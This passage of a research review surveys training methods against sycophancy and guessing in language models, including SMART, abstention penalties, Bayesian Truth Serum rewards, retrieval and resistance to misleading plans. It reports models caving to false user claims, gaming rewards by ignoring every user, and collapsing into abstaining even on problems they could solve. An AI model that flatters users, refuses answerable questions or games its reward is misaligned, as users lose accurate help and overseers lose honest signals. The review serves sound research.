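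The 1.1% figure covers 281 sound claims, all but five of which resembled the training data. It also comes from an automatic judge that did badly elsewhere in the study, where it marked 56% of the shuffled model's replies to faulty claims as correct while separate ratings accepted only 5%. When other language models re-rated 18 of the matched model's replies to sound claims, they found at most one false refusal. Supervised fine-tuning alone had already reached 100% on the faulty claims, so the study can't show whether the reward contributed anything.

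Balanced data can therefore produce more than the partial improvement the shared-machinery view predicts, at least on familiar tasks. However, neither study gave a model good evidence against its earlier answer. When Ma and colleagues tested this directly, joint training on pressure and evidence had mixed results.

### Rewarding correct reasoning

If training teaches shortcuts, rewarding correct answers should help most. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* describes a method called SMART that rewards both the final answer and the steps leading to it. The model first explores many lines of reasoning, and branches more widely where it is less certain how to continue. Each step then earns a progress reward:

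progress = *H*(before the step) − *H*(after the step)

*H*, the entropy of the model's possible answers, measures its uncertainty. If four answers are equally likely, *H* is 2 bits, and a step that rules out two of them lowers *H* to 1 bit and receives a reward of 1. Entropy is low whenever the model is confident, even if it is wrong, so a correct final answer receives a separate reward.

The researchers tested for overcorrection on 1,000 questions that a model had got wrong, with the user tentatively suggesting the right answer. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, along with its accuracy when a user suggested something false.

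| Method | Right despite a user's error | Accepted a user's valid correction |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting, no training | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning against sycophancy | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 50.3% | 79.6% |

A model that believed every user would score 100% in the last column, so the two columns have to be read together. SMART did best on both, which suggests the model became better at judging what users said. In two other models, fine-tuning against sycophancy gave similar acceptance rates of 35.2% and 27.4%, compared with 72.1% and 64.8% for SMART. The overcorrection test doesn't include the original model without a special prompt, so we can't calculate how much acceptance each method lost.

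Rewarding only the final answer was not enough to prevent overcorrection. The paper defines its training cases as ones where the user either challenges a right answer or includes a false statement in the question, so a model could earn the full reward by ignoring every user. Training with SMART used the same kinds of case but did not make the model as dismissive, perhaps because SMART's progress reward favoured working out the answer.

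The gains may not carry over easily. When Mytsyk and colleagues rebuilt SMART for SmolLM3, the share of answers that changed under pressure fell only from 23% to 17%, a difference that could be due to chance. Their version differed from the original in several ways, and they did not test how the model responds to valid corrections.

### Paying more for abstaining than for a wrong answer

To discourage guessing, some rewards give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. A model with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average by answering, so answering pays when

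*p* > λ/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. *TruthRL* (2025) uses this reward with a training method that compares several replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If wrong answers and abstentions both score −1, the model has no reason to prefer either in a group that contains only those two. Scoring abstentions 0 favours them over wrong answers. In *TruthRL*, abstention then became less common in groups that also contained a right answer, which is the intended selective behaviour.

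Models do not always follow the formula. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems with penalties of different sizes. Below a critical penalty, the model kept answering most problems, including many where it should have abstained under the formula. At four times the critical penalty, it abstained even on problems it had always solved before.

At that higher penalty (λ ≈ 9), answering is worthwhile only if the model is right at least 90% of the time. A model that is right on 80% of problems would earn an average of 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1 by answering everything, and 0 by never answering. If it learns to decline before it learns which problems it can solve, declining every problem raises its average reward. School maths is internally checkable, so here a reward for honesty did harm on the kind of task that should be safest according to the checking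 view.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) traced a similar collapse to the hard questions in a mixed training set. The probability of answering fell sharply within ten training steps, even on questions the model could still answer well when forced to. The collapse did not happen when the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions. This result closely parallels that of Wei and colleagues' filter, since in both cases training on questions beyond the model's ability damaged its behaviour on questions it could answer.

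The collapse is hard to reverse. Once a model always abstains, every reply in a group earns the same reward, so training has nothing to reinforce. The penalty for drifting from the original model, which might have pulled it back, had also almost vanished. *KARL* (2026) describes the same problem and proposes a reward that accounts for which questions the model can answer.

*TIAR* (2026) instead makes the reward for abstaining depend on how often the model's other attempts at the question succeed. The reward is 1 if they all fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if they all succeed. The break-even point stays at 50%, but a model loses much more by abstaining on a question it can always answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) discourages blanket refusal by also rewarding the model for identifying the missing information. Such a reply has to fit the particular question, unlike the "I don't know" that earned the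 reward in Shi and colleagues' maths training. The 3-billion-parameter model trained this way became better at handling unanswerable questions and remained strong on answerable ones.

### A reward that needs no answer key

Mytsyk and colleagues tried to reward honesty without telling the training process which answers were right. They used the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule first designed for surveys. The model writes 64 replies to each question, and every reply gives an answer and a prediction of how common each answer will be. An answer earns

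ln(actual share of replies / predicted share of replies)

so it scores well if it is more common than the replies predicted. If 60% of replies say "true" when the prediction was 50%, each of them earns ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18, and each "false" earns ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. A second score rewards accurate predictions. If all the replies agree with the user and all predict that they will, the answers earn nothing.

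In SmolLM3, the share of answers that changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Rewarding answers that matched an answer key reduced the share of changed answers to 5%. The answer key therefore made little difference on this test, probably because the model could already produce most of the correct answers and only had to keep them under pressure.

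The method worked less well on four other models. In three, the share of changed answers stayed about the same or rose slightly. The fourth eventually learned to give the same answers with or without the user's opinion, but its accuracy fell to about 50%. The researchers had to pick an earlier version by hand, using the answer key that the method was meant to avoid. The test also can't distinguish good judgement from stubbornness, because a model that ignored all users would never change an answer.

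Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that the reward favours whatever the model believes. If the model wrongly believes that the cellist is a painter, the training would help it defend that belief. For facts the model doesn't know, it needs outside information.

### Supplying the missing evidence

With retrieval, the model can check the cellist's profession against a text, such as a biography. But the source may be out of date, describe another person with the same name, or be a deliberate fake. Suppose a model would remember the answers to 30% of obscure questions and 97% of questions about famous people. If it instead always follows a source that is right 90% of the time, its accuracy rises by 60 points on the obscure questions and falls by 7 points on the others. These numbers are invented, but the PopQA experiments showed a similar pattern.

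In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) separated execution failures, where a model could reach the answer by itself, from knowledge failures, where it could not. They stopped models partway through a problem and sampled eight continuations. If any continuation was right, they counted the stopping point as an execution failure, and otherwise as a knowledge failure. The division is rough because a model with a 5% chance of success on each continuation would fail all eight about 66% of the time.

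The researchers then restarted the failed attempts with different text added. In the knowledge cases, telling a model to double-check helped modestly, and information about an unrelated problem helped almost not at all. A relevant hint that did not reveal the answer helped much more. Knowledge problems occurred in both maths and science but were more common in science, as the checking view would suggest.

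Lee and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to ask stronger models for help, without showing them the original problem. Training rewarded correct answers, with a deduction for the resources used to reach them. On 1,158 hard problems, the share solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21.2% to 46.0%. Training the same model to search for documents brought the share to 25.8%, and asking a stronger model for help once at the start brought it to 34.1%. When the trained model chose to ask, the answer raised its chance of success by 5.3 percentage points, while more thinking at the same points had essentially no effect.

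The gains were larger in chemistry (from 25% to 71%) than in research-level maths (from 8% to 22%), but outside information clearly helped with both. This supports the prediction that evidence can make up for a lack of knowledge. It only indirectly supports the idea that evidence can repair a mitigation, because no user was pressing a false claim and the helpers were much stronger models. Smaller models also made less use of the hints, so evidence may be least helpful to the models that lack the most knowledge.

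### Learning when to reject a source

Training a model to resist bad sources can make it ignore good ones. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models step-by-step plans for solving a task, some useful and some misleading. They trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems paired only with misleading plans, first by fine-tuning it on correct solutions and then by rewarding it for right answers.

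| Training | No plan | Good plan | Bad plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 80.0% | 46.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 73.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| Fine-tuning and reward | 73.3% | 80.0% | 56.7% |

Fine-tuning made bad plans much less harmful, but good plans stopped helping. Wang and colleagues point out that the training data contain no good plans, so a model that rejects only bad plans and one that ignores every plan have the same training loss. The later reward restored some of the benefit of good plans but removed some of the protection against bad ones. The test had only 30 problems, so a 10-point difference is three problems. On a shopping task, fine-tuning again reduced the damage from bad plans and removed most of the benefit of good ones, and the reward changed little.

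The same researchers tested whether this resistance extended to stored information. The models answered questions with a reliable summary of past records, a corrupted summary or none, and they could always search the original records. The untrained model was right 95.6% of the time with a reliable summary, 21.1% with none and 10.0% with a corrupted one. The corrupted summary therefore made the model less accurate than having no summary, even though the model could check it against the records.

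After training on misleading plans, accuracy with a corrupted summary rose to 14.4%, or 13.3% with the added reward. The percentages match counts out of 90, so the improvement would be three or four questions. The trained models searched the original records somewhat more often when the summary was corrupted, in 72 to 74% of cases compared with 66%, but they still got most of the answers wrong. Learning to distrust bad plans had not taught them to recover the truth from corrupted summaries. It did little damage to their use of reliable summaries, which remained almost as useful as before, at 92 to 94%.
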